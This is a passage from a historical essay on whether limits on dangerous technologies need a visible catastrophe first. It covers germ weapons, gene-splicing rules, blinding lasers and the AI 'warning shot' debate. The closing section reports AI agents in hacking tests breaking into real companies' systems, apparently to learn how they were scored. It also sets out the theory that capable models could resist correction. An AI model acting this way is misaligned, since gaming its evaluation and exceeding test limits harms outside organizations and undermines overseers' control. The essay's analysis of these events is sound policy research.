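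### Recent experiments

Researchers can now test in controlled experiments what earlier researchers had to infer from a single broadcast of *The Day After*. Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells found in 2021 that Americans were less willing to support a nuclear strike after reading a vivid description of its aftermath. In a survey in Britain and the United States published in 2023, Paul Ingram of the University of Cambridge found that people who had just read about nuclear winter were less likely to support nuclear retaliation for a Russian nuclear attack on Ukraine. Words and diagrams evidently can change people's preferences about a particular use of nuclear weapons. But these researchers questioned people almost immediately, and the effects may fade, as the 1983 film's effects on mood did within weeks.

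Changes in public opinion matter more if leaders pay attention to them. In *Atomic responsiveness*, Smetana, Sukin and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do, using 103 members of the British parliament and 420 American and 406 British government employees. Participants imagined being the national security adviser. In one scenario, Iran had killed thousands of American or British troops with missiles and nerve gas. Some participants read that 81 percent of the public supported a nuclear response, and others read that 81 percent opposed it.

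The share who were likely to advise a nuclear strike on Iran depended strongly on the poll they had read:

| Participants | Public opposed | Public in favor |
|---|---|---|
| US government employees | 34% | 57% |
| UK government employees | 26% | 42% |
| UK members of parliament | 19% | 35% |

The result for members of parliament fell just short of statistical significance, probably because the group was so small. The two groups of employees worked on policy but were not senior decision-makers, and Smetana and colleagues recruited them through an online survey platform.

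The sizes of the effects suggest caution in concluding that vivid descriptions move the public and that the public then moves its leaders. Public support differed by about 62 percentage points between the two polls, and officials' advice changed by 16 to 23 points, or roughly 0.3 points for every point of public opinion. If that ratio also held for small changes, a campaign that reduced public support for a strike by 10 points would reduce support among officials by about 3. The experiment was also about using nuclear weapons in a crisis, and an official who refuses to bomb Iran may still oppose a treaty that limits the American arsenal.

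In another scenario, North Korea had already used two nuclear weapons and killed more than 40,000 people, most of them South Korean civilians. Participants were more willing to recommend a nuclear strike than in the Iranian case, and public opinion had a clear effect only on the British government employees. The two scenarios also differ in other ways, since North Korea still had nuclear weapons that a strike might destroy. But the nuclear attack on a city gave participants a new reason to use the bomb, and some would have advised using it even if the public opposed it.

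## Limits set before a catastrophe on biological weapons, gene splicing and blinding lasers

Between 1969 and 1995, governments and scientists limited three technologies without waiting for a famous disaster. President Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, and an international ban followed in 1972. In 1974 molecular biologists paused some of their experiments on gene splicing, the joining of DNA from different organisms. In 1995 governments agreed to ban lasers designed to blind soldiers. All three cases are evidence against the claim that people must see destruction before they accept limits. They are weaker evidence against the strong version of the claim, which concerns radical control, because none of them produced international inspectors or anything like the authority Acheson and Lilienthal had proposed.

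### Germ warfare that few people saw

Japan had already used germs in war. Its army ran a secret program in occupied Manchuria under Shiro Ishii, a military doctor. His Unit 731 deliberately infected prisoners and, by the usual estimate, killed at least 3,000 of them. Japanese aircraft dropped plague-infected fleas on the Chinese cities of Ningbo in 1940 and Changde in 1941, and people there died of plague.

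Chinese officials reported the attacks during the war, but few foreigners could confirm them. After the war, American officials gave Ishii and his colleagues immunity from prosecution in return for their data. In December 1949 a Soviet court tried twelve captured Japanese servicemen for germ warfare, and Western governments dismissed the trial as propaganda. Most people outside China and Japan did not learn about Unit 731 until the 1980s.

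The destruction was real but hardly visible outside China. The American scientists who studied Ishii's data knew more about the destruction than almost anyone else in the West, and they used the data to help build American biological weapons.

### Why Nixon gave up biological weapons

In May 1969 Nixon ordered a review of American policy on chemical and biological weapons. On November 25 he announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, even for retaliation. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. The government destroyed its stockpile over the next three years but continued research on defenses.

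Officials doubted that germs were much use in battle. Infected troops could keep fighting for days while the disease incubated. Wind and sunlight make the dose hard to predict, and a contagious disease might spread to the attacker's own side. The United States could also answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons. William Safire, Nixon's speechwriter, recalled the president saying, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em."

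Another argument was that American research would help biological weapons spread to other countries. Germs are far cheaper to make than nuclear weapons, so they could give a small country the power to kill on a scale that only the great powers had reached. The more the United States developed them, the easier it would be for others to follow. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, made this case to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser and a former Harvard colleague. Meselson had earlier gathered more than 5,000 scientists' signatures on a petition against biological warfare, according to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012). Nixon's science advisers also recommended giving up the weapons. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep some capability, but most of the National Security Council thought it unnecessary.

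Nixon publicly warned of a much larger danger. He said that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. He was predicting harm on a scale close to existential. It is hard to know how much this prediction influenced him, since the announcement also served his wish to look like a peacemaker during the Vietnam War, and the remark Safire recalled is entirely about deterrence.

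Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* points out that Nixon ended the program just when it had "reached fruition" after 25 years, which contradicts the common explanation that the weapons did not work. In secret trials in the Pacific in the 1960s, aircraft had sprayed live germs upwind of caged monkeys on boats, and many of the animals fell ill. The weapon probably could have killed large numbers of people. He lost little by giving it up because he had another weapon that did the same job more reliably.

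### The sheep at Dugway

In March 1968 about 6,000 sheep died or had to be killed in Skull Valley, Utah, some 30 miles from the Army's Dugway Proving Ground. An aircraft had sprayed the nerve agent VX at Dugway in a test the day before the first deaths. The Army compensated the rancher without accepting responsibility.

The deaths fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event well, but their main political effect came almost a year later. In February 1969 Richard McCarthy, a congressman from New York, saw a television program about chemical and biological weapons that included the sheep, and he began asking the Pentagon questions it could not answer well. The Army's plan to ship old gas weapons across the country by rail and sink them at sea caused further embarrassment, as did a nerve gas leak on Okinawa that made 24 people ill in July. Congress restricted the open-air testing and transport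 of lethal agents that November.

This pressure helps explain why the administration reviewed its policy in 1969, but it explains the review's outcome poorly. The incidents that embarrassed the Army mostly involved chemical weapons such as VX, yet Nixon kept his chemical arsenal and promised only not to use lethal gas first. Military officers thought gas was useful and that the Soviet Union had plenty of it, and these considerations apparently mattered more than which weapon had just caused visible harm.

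### The convention and the Soviet program

Britain suggested in 1968 that negotiators deal with biological weapons separately from chemical ones. The Soviet Union objected at first but agreed in 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of germs and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification, and it required members to destroy their existing stocks. The convention went much further than the Geneva Protocol, which had banned only use. Almost every state has since joined the convention.

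The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. American officials accepted these terms partly because Nixon had already decided to give up the weapons whatever other countries did, so they thought Soviet cheating would do the United States little harm.

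Soon after signing the treaty, the Soviet Union began to cheat on a large scale. It set up Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian laboratories and factories that developed weapons from plague, anthrax and smallpox. Including the military's own laboratories, the program came to employ tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned how large it was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. Many Soviet officials had assumed that the American program also continued in secret. Nixon's announcement had not persuaded them that biological weapons were useless or too dangerous to own.

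In April 1979 a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores into the air, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States accused Moscow of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention in 1980, but it had no right to inspect the plant. The biologist Matthew Meselson examined the evidence in the 1980s and found the official story plausible. In 1992, after President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible, Meselson led a team to the city. They mapped where the victims had been on April 2 and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. Animals had died along the same line up to 50 kilometers away.

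The Sverdlovsk accident might have created a demand for stronger control, but Soviet officials hid its cause for 13 years. Foreigners could see that people had died but did not know that a weapon had killed them. The convention's members did agree in 1986 to exchange information each year about their laboratories and unusual outbreaks, but many never sent any.

### The feared accident in gene splicing

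In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus called SV40 into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. SV40 causes tumors in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, heard about the plan from one of Berg's students and telephoned Berg to object. He feared that the altered bacteria might escape, settle in people's intestines and spread cancer. Berg thought this was unlikely but could not rule it out, and he postponed that part of the work.

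The problem grew in 1973, when Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen worked out a simple way to insert foreign genes into bacteria. Enzymes cut open a plasmid, a small ring of bacterial DNA, and another enzyme seals the new gene into it. The bacterium then copies the gene with the rest of the plasmid and passes it on when it divides. Dozens of laboratories could soon do this, including some with little experience of dangerous microbes.

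In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would have joined DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumors, to DNA that can multiply in bacteria. The group also urged caution with other animal genes. The letter had no legal force, but as far as anyone knows, scientists followed it. No one had fallen ill from recombinant DNA, as spliced DNA is called, so they held off only because of predicted harm.

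Nobody had seen the accident Pollack described, but it was easy to picture because parts of it were familiar. Laboratory workers had caught diseases from their own cultures, and millions of people had received polio vaccine contaminated with SV40 between 1955 and 1963. Michael Crichton's novel *The Andromeda Strain* (1969) had also given the public a vivid story about a deadly microbe and a sealed laboratory.

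### How Asilomar matched precautions to risk

About 150 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how to end the moratorium. They could not measure the risk of any experiment, so they ranked experiments by how likely the results seemed to be harmful and demanded stronger containment for those ranked higher.

Containment could be physical or biological. Physical containment kept organisms inside the laboratory. The lowest level required little more than lab coats and a ban on eating at the bench, while the highest required airlocks, showers and treatment of the air leaving the building. Biological containment, which Sydney Brenner of Cambridge strongly promoted, meant using bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Genes from mammals and birds required stricter precautions than genes from frogs or insects, because warm-blooded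 animals were more likely to carry viruses that could infect people. The participants also agreed that nobody should yet attempt certain experiments, such as copying genes from highly dangerous microbes.

The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, turned these principles into guidelines in June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three of biological containment. For the middle biological level, no more than one in 100 million bacteria could keep the inserted gene alive under conditions like those outside the laboratory. A milliliter of dense culture holds roughly a billion bacteria, so the expected number of survivors from a spill of that size would be

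1,000,000,000 × 1/100,000,000 = 10.

Ten weakened bacteria would probably die out, but they explain why the guidelines required physical barriers as well.

The American guidelines bound only researchers with federal funding, though companies mostly followed them voluntarily. Britain and other countries wrote their own rules. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the city council halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1976 while a panel of residents studied them. The panel included a nurse and a former mayor but no molecular biologists. In early 1977 it recommended allowing the work with some added safeguards.

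### Relaxing the rules

In 1977 Congress considered several bills to regulate gene splicing but passed none. As laboratories did more experiments and nobody fell ill, the institutes repeatedly relaxed the guidelines, starting in 1979. By the early 1980s researchers could do most gene splicing at an ordinary bench.

A clean record is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose that laboratories had done 10,000 experiments and each had carried a 0.03 percent risk of an accident. The chance of seeing no accident would have been

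0.9997¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

Ten thousand safe experiments would thus be good evidence against an accident risk of 3 in 10,000 or more per experiment. But if the risk were 1 in 100,000, there would be about a 90 percent chance of seeing no accidents, and even that risk would be too high if the accident were a worldwide epidemic.

Biologists also had direct evidence about how an accident might happen. At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, specialists in infectious disease concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* had lost so many of the traits needed to live in the gut that an inserted gene was very unlikely to make it cause an epidemic. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin then put the DNA of a mouse tumor virus into these bacteria and fed or injected them into mice. The virus infected the mice much less readily this way than on its own. These findings were a better reason to relax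 the rules for ordinary experiments than the clean record was, but they provided little evidence about genes chosen deliberately to make a microbe more dangerous.

### What the scientists left out

Critics objected that the biologists had defined the problem as one of laboratory safety, which they were best qualified to solve. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that they "were making public policy" and making it in private. The organizers had invited 16 journalists and a few lawyers, but hardly anyone who might have asked whether society wanted the technology. In a 2008 essay in *Nature*, Berg acknowledged that the meeting had avoided the ethics of altering human genes and the possible use of the technique in weapons.

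Asilomar's omission of weapons looks especially serious in hindsight. Soviet scientists attended while their government was secretly starting to use genetic engineering to make germs more resistant to antibiotics. Good containment would not have stopped a program whose products were meant to be released. But if the participants had also tried to settle germ warfare and human genetics in four days, they might have settled nothing, and they could at least carry out the rules on laboratory safety themselves.

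The historian Susan Wright, in *Molecular Politics* (1994), also doubted that new evidence alone explains why the rules became weaker. By the late 1970s, universities and companies expected to make money from gene splicing and worried that foreign competitors would overtake them. They had an interest in believing the reassuring evidence, although this does not make the evidence wrong. Self-interest also affected the original decision. On the last evening at Asilomar, lawyers warned the scientists that an injured technician could sue them and that legislators might impose harsher rules if they did nothing. Many participants recalled that this made them more willing to agree.

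### The campaign against blinding lasers

Armies began using lasers to measure distances and guide weapons in the 1960s and 1970s. A strong enough beam can also burn the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and by the 1980s several countries were studying lasers designed to do this. *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996) is an insider's history of the ban, written by a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross, which campaigned for it. In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked a Red Cross conference to declare the use of such lasers against people illegal. A few interested states objected, and most of the rest thought the weapons were science fiction.

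The Red Cross held four meetings of experts on blinding lasers between 1989 and 1991. Supporters of the weapons argued that it was better to be blinded than killed, so the Red Cross brought surgeons and psychiatrists to one meeting to compare blindness with other war injuries. Most governments remained indifferent. Doswald-Beck found that officials readily accepted the need to protect civilians but struggled with the idea of limiting what soldiers could do to each other.

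In September 1994 the Red Cross published a brochure called *Blinding Weapons: Gas 1918...Lasers 1990s?* No pictures of laser victims existed, so the cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. The public was also angry about landmines, and the conference that eventually adopted the ban on blinding lasers had been called to strengthen the rules on landmines. Sweden had to press other governments to leave room for lasers on the agenda. The visible destruction caused by other weapons made the ban easier to promote and negotiate, even though lasers had not yet caused any.

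Doswald-Beck thinks two laser weapons helped the campaign by ending many governments' belief that the problem was far in the future. In the spring of 1995 the Chinese company Norinco offered a portable laser at an arms fair and advertised injury to an enemy's eyes as one of its main uses. The American army was developing a rifle-mounted laser, the Laser Countermeasure System, that could permanently blind people up to a kilometer away.

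In January 1995, the United States was the only delegation to oppose a ban outright. After members of Congress and Human Rights Watch, an American campaigning organization, pressed for a change, Defense Secretary William Perry announced on September 1 that his department would prohibit lasers designed to blind permanently. Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) reports that the government had approved a contract for fifty prototypes of the rifle-mounted laser the day before Perry's announcement. The army received orders to stop that program on October 5, and the conference in Vienna adopted the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons on October 13.

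Fear that the weapons would spread probably mattered as much as sympathy for their victims. According to Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, the Red Cross told governments that a blinding laser would cost no more than an ordinary rifle, and experts expected rich countries to keep their advantage for 20 or 30 years at most. Human Rights Watch believes this convinced armed forces that they would be better off if nobody had the weapons. Meselson made a similar argument about germs. Human Rights Watch campaigned for the ban and has an interest in its success, but Doswald-Beck also reports that American officials justified stopping the rifle-mounted laser as a chance to prevent proliferation.

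### What the protocol allows

The United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) prohibits using laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, even if blinding is only one of their combat functions. It also forbids transferring such weapons to anyone else. States must take precautions against blinding people with other lasers, for example by training their soldiers. The protocol came into force on July 30, 1998.

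The protocol on blinding lasers does not prohibit making or storing them. Ten states wanted to ban production, but four argued that this would require verification and that there was no time to negotiate it. Lasers for measuring distance, aiming weapons or destroying optical sensors remain legal, even if they blind someone by accident. Doswald-Beck argues that this exception cannot cover a beam aimed at a soldier's binoculars, because the beam would leave the binoculars intact and blind the person holding them.

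Weapons meant to dazzle people temporarily also remain legal, and a laser that dazzles at one distance may blind at a shorter one. Human Rights Watch's arms specialist, Stephen Goose, warned in the organization's *HRW Questions US Laser Programs Blinding Laser Weapon Ban Becomes International Law* (1998) that new dazzling weapons could be "blinding laser weapons in disguise."

Doswald-Beck calls the protocol the first ban since 1868 on a weapon that had not yet been used on a battlefield. But the 1899 declaration against gas shells also preceded their use in battle, and armies broke it in the First World War. The laser ban has lasted better, and no army is known to have used lasers to permanently blind enemies in combat. Human Rights Watch offered it in 2015 as a model for banning autonomous weapons, but Crootof (2015) replied in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor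 Precedent* that the two cases differ in crucial ways.

### Cost, imagination and small groups of experts

These limits were accepted in good part because giving up the technology meant losing little. The United States still had nuclear weapons when it gave up biological ones, and armies that renounced blinding lasers kept the other lasers they needed. Biologists lost more, since some of them postponed experiments in a very competitive field, but they expected to resume within months. Stalin, by contrast, would have had to give up his only prospect of matching the American bomb. But how much a government thinks it is losing depends on its beliefs as well as on the weapons it already has. Nixon considered biological weapons dispensable, while Soviet leaders valued them even though they also had nuclear weapons.

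People could also easily imagine the harm from disease and blindness, which helped. But this cannot be enough on its own. British politicians in the 1930s could easily picture bombers over London, and Americans in 1983 had just watched Kansas City destroyed in a television film, yet neither image led directly to control. A clear image of the harm seems to have helped most when the remedy also demanded little of states.

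Small groups of experts mattered most in gene splicing. The scientists who understood the technique knew each other and could fit into one conference center, and a few public agencies paid for most of the work. The scientists were in effect asking one another to stop, whereas Meselson and the Red Cross lawyers had to persuade governments. Bohr, Bush and James Conant had also tried to persuade governments in 1944, with equally good credentials but much less success. Soviet weapons scientists were a close expert community too, but they helped their government hide what it was doing.

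### Telling military and civilian uses apart

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) offers a different explanation, based on the technology itself. Almost every weapon is related to some civilian technology. A treaty partner must see enough to catch cheating, but inspectors who see too much may learn other military or commercial secrets.

Inspectors need to see more when a technology's military and civilian uses are harder to tell apart. A battleship looks nothing like a cargo ship, but a vat that grows vaccine can also grow anthrax. Inspections might also reveal more about a country when the technology has many uses across its armed forces and economy, which Vaynman and Volpe call integration. A visit to a nuclear plant reveals little about a country's tanks, but a visit to a satellite factory could reveal much about its communications, intelligence and industry.

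Combining the two gives four situations:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Fewest obstacles: long-range missiles since 1970 | Little or no inspection: warships, laser weapons |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Intrusive but tolerable inspection: nuclear materials | Control usually fails: modern biotechnology, cyber weapons, satellites since 1970 |

Vaynman and Volpe tested this on 24 military technologies. Long-range missiles are one of their most useful cases because they changed over time. In 1964 a proposed freeze on missiles failed partly because Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets looked different. Washington stopped demanding inspections, and the superpowers then agreed to limits. Better spy satellites and more nearly equal arsenals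 may also have helped, but American intelligence reports of the time mention the new physical differences.

The theory explains the form of these weapons agreements better than their existence. Modern biotechnology belongs in the worst group, where Vaynman and Volpe expect control to fail, but almost every state has joined the Biological Weapons Convention. They count the convention as support because it cannot be verified. That is reasonable given the Soviet program, but it means that almost any outcome would have counted as support for the theory. They class laser weapons as easy to distinguish from civilian lasers, which fits the laser agreement's lack of inspectors. But the negotiators in Vienna had trouble distinguishing between two kinds of military laser, those meant to blind people and those meant to blind sensors.

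Earlier attempts at control also show how much depended on politics, which the theory does not explain. Vaynman and Volpe, whose examples are mostly postwar treaties, consider military and civilian aircraft easy to tell apart, but in the 1930s the resemblance between airliners and bombers was one of the main obstacles to control. They also argue that states could accept nuclear inspectors because nuclear technology has few uses, but Stalin would not accept them in 1946, when they could have revealed the location of his plants to American bombers. The states that accepted such inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 were mostly promising not to build weapons, and the treaty did not require inspectors in Soviet or American bomb factories. Vaynman and Volpe claim only that technology matters when other conditions are equal, and those conditions seldom were equal.

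Their argument does help explain what happened when governments tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. In July 2001, after more than six years of talks, the United States rejected a draft agreement. American officials said it would not catch cheaters and would expose the secrets of drug companies and biological defense laboratories. That autumn someone mailed anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, killing five people. The FBI later concluded that the sender was a scientist at an American army laboratory, though a panel of the National Academies found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove it. The attack was visible and frightening, but in December, with the killer still unidentified, the United States proposed ending the inspection talks altogether. Congress greatly increased spending on vaccines and biological defense.

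## Artificial intelligence and the incidents of 2026

Most proposals to control artificial intelligence rest on predictions of harm. Zaidi and Dafoe warned that AI may have no equivalent of Hiroshima before governments try to control it, and they listed several other ways it differs from the bomb. The most important is that AI's gravest dangers are harder to recognize. People could easily understand how an atomic bomb might kill them, while the danger of AI accidents is more "theory dependent" and can sound like fantasy.

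The theory is that a model trained with rewards for doing well at tasks may learn to pursue something slightly different from what its developers wanted. In a weak model, engineers can fix this fault. A much more capable model with the same kind of fault might resist correction and escape human control. A small failure today is evidence of that danger only to someone who accepts the reasoning that connects the two. In 1945 people needed no such reasoning to expect that a second bomb would do to another city what the first had done to Hiroshima.

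Other differences make AI harder to give up. Private companies develop most of it, and businesses already use it throughout the economy. Outsiders can detect a nuclear test or a missile site more easily than work on an AI model. A country that can already retaliate after a surprise attack gains little from more nuclear weapons, but Zaidi and Dafoe saw no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being worth having. Germ weapons and blinding lasers were easier to renounce because armies had other weapons that could serve the same purposes.

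Influential people expressed alarm about AI before it had caused any disaster, so visible destruction cannot have persuaded them. In May 2023 the heads of three leading developers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. That November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, declared at Bletchley Park in England that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm." In a survey led by Katja Grace around the same time, the median estimate among 2,778 AI researchers was a 5 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. But neither the extinction statement nor the Bletchley declaration was binding.

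### The argument over warning shots

Many people who accept the forecasts doubt that governments will act on them, so they have argued for years about whether a "warning shot" would help. A warning shot is an incident serious enough to reveal a larger danger but small enough to recover from.

The hopeful view is that governments react to events and seldom to predictions. According to *Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pauses and mandatory oversight may be open to discussion only after a concrete incident. Officials can more easily justify responding to a failure that has happened than acting on a scenario. In a conversation published by The Argument, an American magazine, before the incidents of July 2026, Kobe Yank-Jacobs asked what would make voters care more about AI and worried that it would take a crisis.

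*Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* uses Sputnik as a historical example. Americans knew that Soviet science was advancing, but they stayed complacent until the Soviet Union launched the satellite in October 1957. Within a year, Congress passed a law to expand scientific education, and by 1959 the budget of the National Science Foundation had tripled. The example shows that a shock can make institutions act when forecasts have not. But the United States responded by trying to catch up, so the example gives more reason to expect a race than international control.

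Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about advanced AI for longer than almost anyone, denied that a decisive signal would come. Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, began with an experiment from 1968 in which students filled out a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone reported it 75 percent of the time. When three students sat together, only three groups out of eight did, or 38 percent. If the three had acted independently, the chance that at least one of them reported the smoke would have been

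1 − 0.25³ ≈ 0.98.

In Yudkowsky's explanation, each student looked at the others, saw them trying to appear calm, and did not want to look foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false, but it lets everyone know at the same time that leaving is acceptable. He argued that no event would do this for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as capable as people across most kinds of work. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017), from the institute where he works, includes an extract predicting that people who wait for certainty will on average not act "until after it's essentially over."

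The history of AI since then fits his argument fairly well. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists achievements that people once thought would show that general intelligence was near, such as beating humans at Go, passing a Turing test and creating art. AI systems achieved all of them, but people did not agree that general intelligence was near. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay, however, pointed out that people obey fire alarms partly because schools drill them to. This suggests that a signal might work if governments agreed beforehand on how they would respond.

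COVID-19 is the usual counterexample to the hopeful view. Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, treated the pandemic as a warning shot for biological risks and judged that the worldwide response fell far short of what those risks required. *Will there be warning shots?* (If Anyone Builds It) makes a similar case about gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more lethal or more contagious. Experts had warned for years before the pandemic that a laboratory leak might start one. The page concludes that even a clear warning from AI might lead to a minimal response, or to one that backfired.

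A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* replied that Soares had expected governments to be rational and, when they failed to be, concluded that they were hopeless, ignoring cases in which they had responded strongly to threats. Another, on the Alignment Forum's copy, noted that few people in biosecurity policy had been working to prevent gain-of-function research. A disaster can draw attention to a problem, but almost nobody in that field was ready to propose the remedy Soares wanted. Policy did change in May 2025, more than five years after the pandemic began, when President Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. COVID-19 therefore supports a weaker conclusion than Soares drew from it, though five years might be far too long for AI.

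A warning shot can also fail because people disagree about what it was. The essayist Gwern, quoted in a comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, wrote that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation." Some people may see a warning in an event that others consider a minor bug. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* applies this idea to a hypothetical pandemic created with the help of AI. Scientists still dispute the origin of COVID-19, and they might never establish that AI had contributed to another outbreak. Governments would be too busy responding to the pandemic to regulate AI companies, whose work might hardly slow down.

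Some skeptics say in advance that even a very large disaster would barely change their minds. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* cites a forecasting study that asked them to imagine a series of AI disasters that ended by killing 100,000 people or causing more than $10 billion in damage. They would have raised their estimate of the risk from 0.10 percent to 0.25 percent. In terms of odds, this is a change from 1:999 to 1:399, or a factor of

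999 ÷ 399 ≈ 2.5.

For these skeptics, such a disaster would be only about two and a half times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that was not. The post suggests that they may have expected the public to react so strongly that governments would bring AI under control, which would reduce the remaining risk. Someone alarmed by a disaster can still think it left the world safer. The small change in the skeptics' estimates is therefore poor evidence that they would oppose new rules.

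At worst, an incident could convince governments that AI is powerful and that they need more of it. Stalin drew the same conclusion about atomic weapons from Hiroshima. An AI that broke into a well-defended computer system would frighten people, but it would also show every military what such an AI could do for them.

### What happened in July

A real case relevant to this argument occurred in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of many AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, when the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to OpenAI, the attack lasted from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations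 during misconfigured tests.

The incidents fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event fairly well, since they were sudden and unusual, suggested worse harm to come, and became known to the public and most officials at about the same time. They hardly count as visible destruction, because they killed no one and left nothing to photograph. They can help show whether an incident that people can only read about is enough to change belief in existential risk and support for international control.

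METR, a research group that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in, and that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test scored them. People who already accepted the theory could reasonably see this as the predicted fault on a small scale, because the agents had pursued a score in a way nobody intended and had harmed outsiders to do it. A skeptic could also reasonably conclude that the test was badly isolated and that engineers could isolate it better next time. Gwern had predicted this kind of disagreement.

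More warnings followed soon after the first news. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned on September 8 and accused both of acting irresponsibly. Within days, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a senior safety researcher at one of the two largest AI companies put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years above one in ten. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, then published an essay calling for slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) attributes this to the researchers' warnings rather than to the July break-in. People who became more worried that autumn might have been reacting to the break-in, the researchers or the executives.

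### Responses up to December 2026

Members of Congress acted within days of learning that OpenAI's agents were involved. One House bill would let the government restrict or shut down risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Two representatives from opposite parties introduced another, which would create security standards for AI agents (Sabin, 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*). A Senate subcommittee then held a hearing on "rogue AI." Its Republican chairman, Josh Hawley, thought companies should pay for the damage their systems cause, but senators disagreed about whether slowing down would give China the lead (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Altman declined an invitation to testify.

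President Trump refused to slow AI development because he feared China would gain an advantage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that he encouraged the industry to police itself and in September signed a voluntary accord with six of its leaders, under which internal and outside auditors would assess safety.

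Two sources cover the weeks after the midterm elections of November 3, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) follows the new Congress's plans, and *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (Tom's Guide, 2026) describes a test of chatbots by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal policy for Congress. The table lists the main American responses and shows which had begun before the July break-in.

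| Date in 2026 | Response | Under way before July? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout the year | Several states pass AI laws | Partly; a California law took effect in January | AP |
| March | White House asks Congress for laws on children's safety, electricity prices, copyright and other AI issues | Yes | AP |
| July 23 | House bill to let the government shut down risky models | Not publicly | Baeza Garcia |
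| September 3 | House bill on security standards for agents | Not publicly | Sabin |
| Early September | Senator Bernie Sanders proposes banning superintelligence, or AI that surpasses people | Unclear | Blaze Media |
| September 12 | Amodei calls for slower development; Altman and Musk agree | Partly; Musk had signed a call for a pause in 2023 | Blaze Media |
| September 29 | An advocacy group sues OpenAI over the break-in | No | Liu |
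| September 29 | Trump and six company leaders sign the voluntary accord | Unclear | AP |
| September 30 | Senate hearing on rogue AI | No | Liu |
| Autumn | Trump rejects slowing development | Yes; he had long opposed restrictions | Los Angeles Times |
| November | More than two dozen House members from both parties form a caucus on AI safety and innovation | Unclear | Lau and colleagues |
| November | Representative Lori Trahan revises the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting | An earlier version existed | Lau and colleagues |
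| November | Senator Maggie Hassan plans hearings on the GAO's tests | The GAO ran the tests months earlier | Tom's Guide |
| Early December | A group called Irreplaceable campaigns to halt all development of the most advanced AI | Unclear | AP |

The incidents moved AI up the agenda, since several of the bills and the hearing were explicitly about them, but they had not yet produced much control over AI. In early December, almost five months after the break-in, AP found no clear consensus in Congress on what a law should contain, and lawmakers still disagreed about whether federal rules should override state ones. The most radical proposals came from those who lacked the power to adopt them, such as Sanders and the Irreplaceable campaign, modeled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Trump could have done more but accepted only voluntary audits.

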